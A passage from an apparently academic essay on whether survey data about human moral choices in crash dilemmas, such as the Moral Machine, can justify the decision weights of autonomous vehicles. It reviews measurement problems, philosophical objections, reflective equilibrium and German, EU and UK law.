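In the sixth study, crossing at a red light multiplied a pedestrian's odds of dying by 0.61 compared with crossing lawfully, although the team had expected it to raise them. Looking at the picture again, they realised that participants might have thought the red light applied to the car. For the laboratory study they drew separate lights for the car and the pedestrians, and crossing on red then multiplied the odds of dying by 3.63. The weight on breaking the law went from −0.49 to 1.29. A modeller who had only the sixth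 study would have built a car that favours pedestrians who cross illegally. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the traffic light may not explain the entire change.

### Approving of a car and buying it

An earlier set of surveys also gave a different result for the choice between one passenger and one pedestrian. Bonnefon and colleagues asked 451 Americans whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save various numbers of pedestrians, and 23% approved when it could save only one. In the first study by Frank and colleagues, 69% of observers sacrificed the passenger to save one pedestrian. Both groups were American and answered online, but Bonnefon's participants judged whether a sacrifice was right, while Frank's had to click on one of two pictures. A modeller would get a weight that favours the passenger from Bonnefon's data and one that favours the pedestrian from Frank's.

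The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues are better known for the gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When participants placed the most moral programming on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median answer was 85.

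In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone, sometimes a family member. They still tended to rate sacrificing the passengers to save pedestrians as moral. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each car from 1 to 100, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 for one that would protect them even if ten or twenty pedestrians died.

In the fourth survey, 267 participants gave all their judgments in the same unit by dividing 100 points among several algorithms, including one that kills its own passenger to save ten people. The median for this algorithm was 50 points when they judged how moral it was, 50 when they judged how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and 33 when they considered buying it. The same people gave all three answers, so random differences between samples cannot explain the lower number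 for buying.

When 393 people considered a law requiring autonomous cars to minimise casualties, their median likelihood of buying one was 21 with the law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying a safer technology. They add that these were early attitudes to a new issue and might not last. The purchase was also hypothetical, since none of the participants could yet buy such a car.

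*Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* reports a suggestion by Martin and colleagues that the conflict may disappear when people explicitly take the perspectives of both occupants and pedestrians. Online studies by Frank and colleagues give some reason to try this, because observers answered much like passengers. A survey that does not mention perspective may therefore mostly collect the passenger's view.

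### Virtual reality and text

Some researchers use virtual reality because what people do in a realistic scene may differ from what they say about a written one. The two did differ in the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In one experiment in *Virtual Morality*, 10% of the participants who read the dilemma found it acceptable to push him, but 63% of those who faced it in a headset pushed him. When the readers were asked what they would do, the figure was again 10%. The paper's explanation is that seeing the deaths makes the outcome count for more than the act of pushing.

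Pucci and Gagliardi list about ten comparisons between moral choices made in virtual reality and in text in their review of 29 papers. In each comparison that used a trolley or footbridge dilemma, participants more often sacrificed one person to save several in virtual reality. The difference ranges from 5 percentage points to more than 50.

Judgments in traffic dilemmas seem much less sensitive to the format. In their 2019 follow-up, Sütfeld and colleagues showed 85 people the same kinds of choices as a realistic street and as text with simple symbols. About half wore a headset and the others used an ordinary screen. A second study made the same comparison with another 93 people, all in headsets. In every condition, participants usually saved children and rarely saved the elderly. The team concluded that the methods measure very similar things.

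One reason may be that in the footbridge dilemma, a rule against killing conflicts with saving more lives, and the format changes how vivid each side is. In most traffic dilemmas, people only compare victims. The driver is also already steering, so staying in the lane and hitting someone may not feel like doing nothing.

Despite this similarity, the weights a modeller would use can change a great deal with the format. In the second study, being elderly lowered a person's value by 6.9 on average, but changing from text to the realistic street raised the value of elderly people by 4.6. The choices still mostly went against the elderly. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" may reduce a person to their age, which would be a bias in the text, or that participants may have found it hard to see that the virtual figure was old, which would be a failure of the graphics. The experiment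 cannot separate these explanations.

Several other comparisons were inconclusive. For example, the 95% interval for the headset's effect on the value placed on young people runs from −2.3 to 4.4, which is compatible with no difference between headset and screen but also with a fairly large one.

### Asking the same person again

Even when the question stays the same, one person can give different answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependants. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. Over two weeks and up to ten sessions, they saw the same three easy pairs and three hard pairs twice per session, mixed in with many others.

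The team measured stability as the percentage of times that people gave their more frequent answer. Stability was at least 99% for the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for the hard ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 59%, because the more frequent answer always makes up at least half of the answers.

A logistic model allows for some inconsistency, but if researchers ask only once, the modeller cannot tell whether a split result comes from people who disagree with one another or from people who change their minds. A vote or a protected share for minorities makes sense if people disagree, but not if the minority consists of different people each day.

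Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Models of an imaginary person who always follows the same rule agreed on 89%. The team took this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

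That conclusion is too strong. The imaginary person never makes a mistake, but real people whose weights stay constant would also produce models that differ if they occasionally slipped. The comparison between people is uneven too, because the team trained those models on all of a person's sessions and the models for comparing a person with themselves on a single session. With less data, two models of the same person will differ more by chance. People therefore probably agree with themselves more than the gap of seven points suggests.

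The finding about close calls is more solid. People changed their answers most when their own fitted weights gave the two patients nearly the same score. For the hard pairs, they also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste was probably not the cause. Unfortunately, close calls are also the most informative questions, because a dilemma that people find hard shows roughly how much an extra life counts against a swerve. A choice on which nearly everyone agrees, such as saving ten people rather than one, reveals little about this.

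This also affects surveys that adapt to the respondent. In active learning, a program uses earlier answers to select the next question, often one whose answer it cannot yet predict. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the usefulness of active learning depends on the model's assumptions and on how much a person's answers are likely to vary.

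Boerstler and colleagues studied kidney allocation, not driving, and they warn that other moral choices may be more or less stable. The evidence they cite that comes closest to driving is a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment when they saw trolley-type dilemmas again. A traffic survey could easily measure this by repeating a few of its dilemmas a week later.

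### Reporting a range

A modeller should offer respondents at least one neutral answer, and preferably both "Both outcomes are equally bad" and "this feature should not count". These lead to the same choice in a simple dilemma but mean different things. Someone who is undecided between a man of fifty and a man of sixty may well choose when the second man is ninety, but someone who rejects age as a reason will not. The modeller should include the first answer when estimating the weight on age and treat the second as a request to remove that weight.

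Researchers can next vary the format by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, perspectives and pictures, and estimate how much the weight changes between them. A larger sample does not reduce this variation. In the first study by Bigman and Gray, about 1,200 people had the option of choosing equal treatment, so the sampling error for a single percentage was roughly one point. In the second study, which used the new wording, the figure for age was 16 points lower.

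The results can then go into the vehicle's model as a range. If each neutral answer counts as half a vote for each side, and everyone else is assumed to have saved the young, the two studies by Bigman and Gray give weights on youth of 0.46 and 0.82. The study by Paulo and colleagues gives 1.35. If a child is in the car's lane, an elderly person is in the other lane, and swerving has an invented penalty of 1, the car hits the child with either of the first two weights and swerves into the elderly person with the third.

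A designer can run the model with both ends of the range in many simulated situations. The exact value matters only where the decision changes. In those situations, the survey has not settled the question, and averaging the three weights would hide this. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that different methods may be measuring different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that have not yet solidified. If so, there is no single true weight for a better survey to find.

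Two preferences have kept the same direction in every format researchers have used to test them. People save humans rather than animals, both in forced choices and on sliders with a neutral position, although Bigman and Gray did not ask about animals. People also give weight to the number of lives, with or without a neutral answer, in text and in virtual reality. The size of this second preference is much less certain. In the online studies by Frank and colleagues, a second passenger nearly doubled the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian, but the effect reversed in one small group of hurried participants.

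The preference for people who obey the law is fairly robust if respondents understand the traffic lights. The preference for the young appears in most formats but becomes a minority view when the neutral option is worded as equal treatment. Preferences for women, fit people and people of high status largely depend on forcing respondents to choose. Whether respondents favour passengers or pedestrians varies from one study to another, so modellers have no stable value to use for that choice.

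## Whether human choices can justify a vehicle's policy

Suppose a future survey solves all these measurement problems. Its sample is representative, its answer options are neutral, and repeating it gives the same result. In this survey, 67.5% of people want a car to spare an executive rather than a homeless person, and 32.5% want the opposite. That 35-point gap matches the Moral Machine's effect of social status, which *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives as 0.35. In a logistic model, the weight on being an executive would be 0.73. Should an engineer put that weight into a car?

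Most philosophers who write about data on human moral choices would say that these choices cannot justify a vehicle's policy, but they would give different reasons. Some of those reasons would also rule out weights on age or on the number of lives.

### Keeling's objections

In the 2017 commentary on the driving experiment, Keeling challenged the step from data to design. The challenge rests on three premises:

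1. People's moral intuitions vary with context, but this does not show that no general moral principle holds.
2. "People do X" does not entail "cars ought to do X".
3. Designers have time to think, which drivers in an emergency lack, so a moral theory is a better starting point than drivers' snap judgments.

The point about context responds to a remark by Sütfeld's team that no "ground truth" in our ethical intuitions holds in every context. Keeling reads this as particularism, the view that no set of principles determines what is right in every case. Varying intuitions are weak evidence for that view, because the same principle can require different actions in different situations. Under a rule to minimise deaths, for example, a car should swerve away from five people if one person is in the other lane, but not if ten are. People may also be mistaken in some contexts.

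Because of the gap between "is" and "ought", the researchers cannot validly infer what a vehicle should do from human choices alone. They would have to claim openly that human snap judgments determine what is right in a crash, and then defend that claim. Keeling doubts that anyone can defend it, because pressure impairs people's ability to think critically.

The doubt about time pressure applies to values measured when people had one or four seconds to choose. It has less force against the Swedish road-safety survey, whose respondents had no collision to avoid. Better surveys can therefore overcome this objection, but people's judgments, however long they think, do not by themselves establish what a vehicle ought to do.

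Keeling recommends starting from one of our best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, even if the car later learns to improve on it. The commentary compares this with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. A designer would rather start from that theory than from ordinary people's decisions, because so much thought has gone into it. But the comparison also supports using human judgments. Expected utility theory explains how to combine utilities with probabilities, and usually takes the utilities themselves from somebody's preferences, so a car that had only the theory could not choose a path.

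Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that many, and arguably all, ethical theories also rely on intuitions, including some about particular cases. A designer who ignores the public therefore relies on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose lives may be quite unusual and whose judgments also change with the wording of a case.

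Keeling's two examples of good theories, contractualism and utilitarianism, may conflict over whether to favour the executive. A contractualist asks which rule people would accept if they did not know who they would be in the crash, and someone who might be either victim has good reason to want an equal chance. A utilitarian compares how much well-being would be lost with each death, and one who counted only remaining years of life might favour the executive, because homeless people die younger on average.

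### Four uses for the data

Sütfeld and colleagues replied in 2018 that their work does not depend on particularism. They argued that if intuitions vary with context, researchers who want to know what people do in traffic should test them in something like traffic, whether or not general principles exist. This answers the point about context well. They also denied wanting to "unreflectively copy human behavior".

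They then turned to the moral theories that Keeling recommends, which conflict with one another. Utilitarianism would sacrifice innocent bystanders to reduce total harm. It also lacks an objective measure of harm, which is the most important point for an engineer.

Two of their other arguments are weaker. They object that calling a theory "best" places it on a quantitative scale and so casts doubt on whether it is normative, but people can rank theories by the quality of the arguments for them without measuring anything. They also take the high agreement among their drivers as a sign that the decisions were not arbitrary. Agreement makes it unlikely that the drivers chose at random, but the drivers could still share a prejudice.

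The reply ends by listing four roles for data, and each role needs its own normative premise. The table adds these premises and applies them to the preference for executives.

| Role of the data | Premise it needs | Consequence for the weight on status |
|---|---|---|
| Guide the choice between conflicting theories | A theory that fits public intuitions has a better claim to guide policy | Supports a theory that favours executives |
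| Supply initial values | If a justified rule sets the direction, the public's trade-off is a reasonable default | No weight, unless a justified rule already favours executives |
| Reveal neglected factors | Theories can overlook things that matter | Status becomes a topic for discussion |
| Prompt re-evaluation of a theory | A clash with common intuitions is a reason to look again | Philosophers re-examine theories that ignore status |

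Using data on human moral judgments to choose between moral theories requires a stronger assumption than other uses of the data. It would let a majority decide which theory applies wherever theories conflict, and the majority might prefer a theory because it agrees with their prejudices.

Using human judgments as initial values assumes only that a planner needs some number and that an engineer's private guess is no better justified than the public's answer. But a rule that fixes only a weight's direction leaves its size open to bias. An initial value also stays in the software until somebody revises it, so someone has to be responsible for revising it.

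Looking for neglected factors requires almost no assumptions, although the team's example, the value of animals, is a poor one because utilitarians have counted animal suffering since Bentham. Re-evaluation is also harmless, since a philosopher may either revise the theory or conclude that the public is wrong. Of these three roles, only supplying initial values provides numbers for the car's decision model, and it can do so only after an argument has established that the feature should count at all.

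### Facts in the service of principles

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that learning ethics from preferences does not bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". Even if few people are honest, it does not follow that dishonesty is ethical. A designer can make such arguments valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values. But that premise is unacceptable, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. The designer could exclude bad behaviour from the data, but then the machine's ethics would come from whoever decided what was bad.

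The Moral Machine did not test preferences about race. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker argue that the resulting values are neither an accurate picture of a culture, since they omit a widespread bias, nor ethically sound, since nobody has evaluated the remaining preferences. The first complaint is a little unfair, because a study can be accurate without covering every prejudice. The lack of ethical evaluation is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the weights, because a designer who excludes race on principle but includes status because the public favours executives is applying two different standards.

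In their own proposal, ethical principles set the conditions that an action must meet, and observation shows whether it meets them. For example, a driver may want to join a busy road without waiting for a gap. This can be acceptable where other drivers expect it and make room, but where they don't, it is dangerous and waiting produces more expected utility. A survey of local opinion is useful because opinion affects how other drivers behave, and therefore what will happen. The preference for executives has no such effect on the outcome of a crash.

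In another of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. Their principle of respect for autonomy forbids a plan that the driver must believe is incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has consented. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, while braking may or may not cause a collision with the car behind. The car should therefore brake, and there is little point in asking drivers for their opinion.

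The principle is much less helpful when neither harm is certain. When the car must endanger either the man or the boy, each path might leave everyone unharmed, so neither is certain to defeat anyone's plans and both pass the test. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker would then choose between the paths using another of their principles, maximising expected utility, which requires a number for each harm. They show that preferences cannot supply the principles, but their approach still needs a source for the numbers.

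### Dilemmas as a test of ethics

Researchers may also use human choices to test a system after building it. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) objects to using dilemmas as a benchmark, which is a dataset with a measure of performance. If 67.5% of the people in the dataset spare the executive, a program that also spares the executive scores better than one that ignores status. The score measures agreement with the respondents, but researchers may present it as a measure of ethics.

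LaCroix argues that this misunderstands what dilemmas are for. Philosophers change a case until people's intuitions change and then look for an explanation. Foot's comparison of the tram driver with the judge worked this way. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, likewise finds that trolley cases are more like laboratory experiments than model building.

Paulo and colleagues see a possible defence of the Moral Machine here, because it also presents a series of cases whose answers researchers can compare. Its design might need small changes. Suppose people favour an executive over a homeless person but want equal treatment for an executive and a cleaner. The contrast would suggest that they are reacting to homelessness rather than economic contribution, which would be worth knowing even if no car should act on it.

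LaCroix also claims that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design, but this is too strong for some cases in these datasets. It would be wrong for a car to kill a pregnant woman to save a cat, and a benchmark of such clear cases could detect faulty software. Passing it would not show that the car's decisions are good in contested cases. Using the benchmark would also require an argument that these cases have clear right answers, because agreement alone does not prove that they do.

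Someone who believes there are no objective moral facts might reply that social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because researchers often think they are measuring something more. That mistake could have commercial consequences if a manufacturer called a car ethical because it did well on trolley problems. Calling the result "agreement with survey respondents" would prevent the confusion, but the manufacturer would still need a reason to build a car that follows the respondents' judgments.

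### Acceptance as a condition for safety

Awad and colleagues argue that a vehicle's policy should take account of human choices because AVs can save lives only if people are willing to use them. Almost everyone accepts the normative premise that designers ought to prevent deaths. The rest of the argument is an empirical claim that people will avoid cars whose crash behaviour they dislike.

If this claim is true, the argument is strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and that AVs would kill only 200 if everyone used them. If the benefit grows in proportion to use, each percentage point of adoption saves eight lives a year. One person dies whether the vehicle spares the executive or the homeless person. If ignoring status put off 1% of users, a manufacturer who wanted to save as many lives as possible would have to build in the preference for executives.

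The same calculation would justify a racial preference if enough customers demanded one, so the premise about preventing deaths needs an independent limit. Customers may well demand cars that ignore status, since about 90% of the people Bigman and Gray asked chose the car that ignored personal features. The acceptance argument needs data on which policies would make people refuse to use AVs, and weights from dilemmas do not provide this.

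Whether a policy is accepted also depends on who is judging it. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, recounts how Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. Surveys had suggested that buyers wanted this, but the remarks caused a public outcry, and von Hugo later said they had been taken out of context. Nyholm suggests that the critics may not have pictured themselves as owners of such a car.

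Nyholm gives three reasons to doubt that lay attitudes make good normative premises. Most people have little experience with self-driving cars and may change their minds. Surveys typically record preferences without asking for a justification. People also want others to drive cars that minimise harm, but prefer their own car to protect them. No single policy for all cars can satisfy both wishes, although they do not strictly contradict each other.

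The lack of reasons is the most important of the three, because more experience would not remedy it. Someone who spares the executive might explain that executives contribute more to society. Others could then ask whether this is true and whether it should ever influence a car's decision. They cannot examine the person's reasoning if the only answer given is "executive".

Savulescu and colleagues also question whether designers must treat any reluctance to buy a more ethical car as fixed. Governments can offer incentives to buy one, or even compel people to do so. Leaving the decision to the market would let each buyer benefit from other people's sacrifices while avoiding their own.

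Some philosophers would instead let owners choose their car's ethical settings, so that the car acts on its owner's values. This makes the owner's consent the justification, but the homeless person in the road has not consented. Nyholm considers a compromise in which every car must stay within certain limits, but owners may choose to be more altruistic than those limits require. A passenger could then accept more risk to protect others, but could not shift risk onto people of lower status.

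### Popular support as a moral licence

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris argues against the idea that popularity can give permission to kill. He attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine team: find out what the public prefers, use this to claim popular acceptance and reassure buyers, treat that acceptance as moral permission, and conclude that vehicles may sacrifice people outside to save those inside. Harris thinks the argument fails at every step.

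The argument is invalid without a further premise, because people's agreement on a policy does not by itself permit a vehicle to follow it. But this reconstruction is not entirely fair to the team, who wrote that their data should not be the final word. Its last step also does not reflect their findings, since their respondents slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers.

Harris compares the project to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that this kind of objection may assume a single moral truth independent of what anyone thinks, which is controversial. A simpler reply is that a vehicle policy, unlike the shape of the Earth, imposes risks on people, and those people have a claim to be heard even if they can be wrong about ethics.

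Paulo and colleagues also reject Harris's appeal to existing law. They argue that laws can be immoral and that legislators can change them in response to public opinion, so a conflict with the law does not by itself make a preference immoral. They add that neither majorities nor moral philosophers are always right about morality. On philosophers, they cite experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no level of philosophical expertise that reduced the influence of question order and framing on moral judgments.

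Savulescu and colleagues argue that democracy gives public preferences a more limited role. A law can be legitimate without popular support if the public took part in the process that produced it, for example by electing the legislators. While people are still debating which policy to adopt, a policy's agreement with public preferences counts in its favour, but other reasons can outweigh it.

How much a majority's preference should count depends on who bears the risk. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population in which the 70% who are elderly vote that cars should save the elderly. They would give majorities a decisive role, except when the vote is directed against an identifiable minority. By this standard, the preference for saving executives over homeless people is suspect, because nearly everyone who votes for it knows that they are not homeless. A policy of saving the larger group avoids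 this problem, because few people can know which group they will be in, and on average the policy lowers everyone's risk. Preferences based on age fall in between, because most people will be both young and old during their lives, but a seventy-year-old voter will not be young again.

A voting system that uses answers from the Moral Machine survey also lacks the authority of an election, because the site's visitors were not an electorate. According to Nyholm, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich wants to treat the programming of AVs as a political problem, to be solved through democratic deliberation among people who disagree. An ordinary ballot may not be enough. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare ways of deciding how far personal responsibility should affect access to healthcare. They find that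 referendums often give coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. Fitted weights are far more detailed than a yes or no vote, but they also leave out that reasoning.

### When many judges agree

Another possible premise is that the majority of a large group is likely to be right. In 1785, the mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that makes this precise. If each of 101 judges independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. As the number of judges grows, this probability approaches 100%.

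Condorcet's jury theorem applies only if the question has a right answer and the judges are independent and do better than chance. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time, and adding judges lowers that chance further. The number of decisions in the Moral Machine experiment, forty million, therefore cannot show whether they are strong evidence for a correct answer or a precise measurement of a common mistake.

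Savulescu and colleagues still give agreement some weight. They assume that intuitions about cases can justify moral views, and that an intuition gains support if people in different cultures share it. This support disappears if the intuition turns out to come from prejudice or bias. They mention research showing that mood and framing influence answers to trolley dilemmas, and point out that almost everyone once accepted views about women that we now regard as prejudice.

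The preference for executives appeared all over the world, but it tends to be stronger in countries with greater income inequality. If inequality teaches people to value the rich more, they would have this preference whether or not it was right, so their agreement would be poor evidence for it. The correlation does not prove that inequality has this effect, but it is a good reason not to rely on the agreement. It is much less obvious how to explain away the preference for saving more lives.

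Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that a good policy must balance public moral judgments with moral theory. A car that learns from people's judgments may also learn their prejudice and egoism, while one that follows only moral theory may become what the philosopher Derek Leben calls a morally superior "robot villain", whose decisions its users reject.

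### Letting principles and intuitions correct each other

The most developed attempt at such a balance starts from reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls outlined in 1951. A person compares their judgments about cases with their general principles and revises whichever seems less secure until the judgments and principles agree. They might give up a principle because it requires killing a bystander, or give up a judgment because no defensible principle supports it.

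Savulescu and colleagues adapt this method to public policy and call the result Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP). It has three main stages:

1. **Screen the data.** Researchers check that the sample is representative, that people understood the question and had time to reflect, and that their answers do not depend on mood or wording. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do.
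2. **Look for coherence.** Policymakers and experts, ideally after citizens' juries have discussed the issue, compare the remaining preferences with several ethical theories and principles.
3. **Recommend a policy.** A preference has a stronger claim to shape policy the more theories support it. The method rejects preferences that most reasonable theories oppose, however popular they are.

CREP's normative premise is that a policy is better justified, and acceptable to more people, if several competing moral theories support it. Unlike Rawls's method, CREP does not try to find the correct theory, so it suits people who must decide before philosophers agree. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a similar approach, a hybrid of top-down principles and bottom-up learning, with kidney allocation as their test case. CREST-SG, a national research programme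 in Singapore, is built around collective reflective equilibrium and includes AI as one of its four areas, according to a job notice that Bauer (2026) posted on the Experimental Philosophy Blog.

Savulescu and colleagues apply CREP to gender, age, disability and the number of lives, but not to social status. The preference for executives conflicts with Kantian ethics, because all people have equal dignity, and with contractualism, because nobody behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance" knows whether they will be the executive. Utilitarianism might give it some indirect support through life expectancy. Because the preference conflicts with two of the three theories, policymakers using CREP should reject it even if 67.5% of the public share it.

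Saving the larger group has much stronger support. Utilitarianism and contractualism both favor it, while a strict Kantian view might require tossing a coin to give everyone an equal chance. In a study of intensive care that the paper cites, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives rather than one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin.

Counting the theories that support a preference does not settle every case, however. The same two theories support considering age and the number of lives, yet Savulescu and colleagues treat age more cautiously and call for further deliberation. Their caution is reasonable, but it comes from judgment about the details, not from the count. The count also depends on which theories are included, and adding a second version of Kantian ethics could turn two against one into a tie. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no recipe for handling a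 common intuition that some theories support and others reject.

Their screening of the Moral Machine data was also too lenient. They concluded that the results were probably not due to framing, partly because written and pictorial descriptions produced the same answers. They did not discuss the lack of a neutral option, though adding one greatly changes the results for gender and status. A stricter screening would have excluded both preferences at the first stage.

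For an engineer, CREP mainly determines which features may enter the utility function. It supports counting the number of lives saved, but it doesn't determine how many injuries are as bad as one death. A survey could supply that ratio because several theories now support giving weight to saving more lives. The ratio would then serve as an initial value, which is the role that Sütfeld and colleagues proposed.

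Deliberation can also change the form of the function. In the intensive-care study, participants mostly favoured an infant who would live much longer than another, but preferred to toss a coin when the difference was small, such as 41 years against 40. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might likewise save a ten-year-old rather than an eighty-year-old, but choose at random between a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old. With a fixed weight per year of age, a planner that picks the highest score would always save the younger person, even if they were younger by a single year. The model would need a threshold below which a difference in age does not count, and researchers would have to ask people where that threshold should be.

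## Removing or correcting weights to satisfy law and ethical rules

If policymakers decide that social status should not count, an engineer has to remove it from a model already fitted to people's choices. Sütfeld and colleagues proposed a filter in which designers change or exclude any weight that conflicts with the law or with ethical theory. The filter needs rules for which weights may stay and a way to remove the others without related features reproducing their effect.

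### The German ethical rules

Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen experts, including lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop, to write the first official guidelines on such choices. This group, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules, two of which directly concern the weights.

Rule 7 gives human life top priority. A car's software must accept damage to animals or property if this can prevent injury to a person. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people based on personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

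| Moral Machine preference | German rules |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Rule 7 requires it |
| More lives over fewer | Rule 9 leaves it partly open |
| Young over old | Rule 9 forbids it |
| Women over men | Rule 9 forbids it |
| Fit over large | Rule 9 forbids it |
| High status over low | Rule 9 forbids it if status is a personal feature |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Rule 9 protects people who did not help create the risk |
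| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | No explicit rule |
| Staying on course over swerving | No explicit rule |

The conflict is sharpest over age, because the preference for sparing the young was among the three strongest on the website. Awad and colleagues read rule 9 as leaving open whether to save the larger group, and point out that the public would strongly support doing so.

In its own explanation, the Commission is more restrictive, accepting programming that minimises the number of victims if this lowers every road user's risk equally. Everyone then has a reason to agree to the policy before anyone knows who will be hit, as with compulsory vaccination. This condition is hard to meet. In an invented example, minimising the number of victims lowers a bus passenger's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 5, but raises a cyclist's from 10 to 11 because cyclists usually travel alone.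 Fewer people might die overall, but cyclists would have no reason to agree.

The Commission refuses to let a car sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. It could not agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only limit the number of deaths. In every Moral Machine dilemma, one group is safe unless the car swerves, so visitors who chose to swerve to save the larger group chose the kind of sacrifice the Commission rejects. Researchers running a survey for German designers would have to state who was in danger before the car acted and estimate separate weights for the two kinds of case.

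The rules are also unclear about passengers. People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't, but the Commission imposes no duty on passengers to give up their own lives. The programmer therefore has no clear instruction for one of the Commission's examples, in which a car on a hillside road must either drive over a cliff or head towards children playing ahead.

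Rule 8 casts doubt on the whole model. Under the rule, nobody can program an ethically unquestionable choice between one life and another, because the right decision depends on the specific situation. A human driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. Courts judge culpability afterwards, and a programmer cannot turn their judgments into a general rule in advance. This is a good reason to design cars that avoid dilemmas and to have an independent agency learn from crashes, as the Commission recommends, but a car that does face a dilemma will still take one path or the other.

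### What the law requires

Germany put part of this into law in 2021. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill on autonomous driving, sets three requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system:

- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
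- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them by personal features.

Parliament's transport committee recommended adoption in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), with amendments that left these three requirements unchanged. The vehicle approval rules in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026, require a car to detect people, animals and objects, weigh the risks to all affected interests in line with the three requirements, and choose its manoeuvre accordingly.

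German law therefore requires a car to weigh risks but doesn't specify the weights. The three requirements don't mention the number of people at risk. The ban on using personal features refers only to danger to life, so read literally, it does not cover a choice between two minor injuries, although rule 9 does. The licensing authority can demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, which would let it look for forbidden weights.

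The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. It also prohibits cars from putting the lives of people inside them above those of people outside. Britain has taken a more general approach. A UK government policy paper made recommendations for a new safety framework, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the details to a separate statement of safety principles.

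An expert group set up by the European Commission and chaired by Bonnefon, of the Moral Machine team, published non-binding advice in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group considers a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car distributed risk fairly and followed the other ethical and legal principles throughout the events leading up to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. It does not prescribe an outcome for each dilemma.

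One way to judge whether harm is distributed fairly is to compare each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists suffered 10% of deaths but accounted for 4% of time on the road, the ratio would be 2.5. Policymakers could then require cars to slow down near cyclists or give them more room, provided total harm to other road users did not rise. This would protect cyclists more without treating their lives as more valuable, and the numbers would come from crash statistics instead of moral preferences.

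The experts also suggest that cars might be more cautious around young children, because their movements are hard to predict. Age would then affect the estimated probability of a collision but not the weight on the person's life.

### The human rights objection

Legal critics of the Moral Machine argue that cars programmed with its preferences would violate human rights. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life, and Article 14 prohibits discrimination in securing the Convention's rights. If cars always hit the older person in one country and the child in another, each country's law would protect some lives less than others. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, describes a related concern about dignity, that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions could be understood as accepting that human lives have unequal worth.

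The critics also doubt that a survey would help a manufacturer in court. Negligence law asks what a reasonable person would have done. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court held that judges answer this by applying a legal standard, and that evidence of what actual people would have done is irrelevant.

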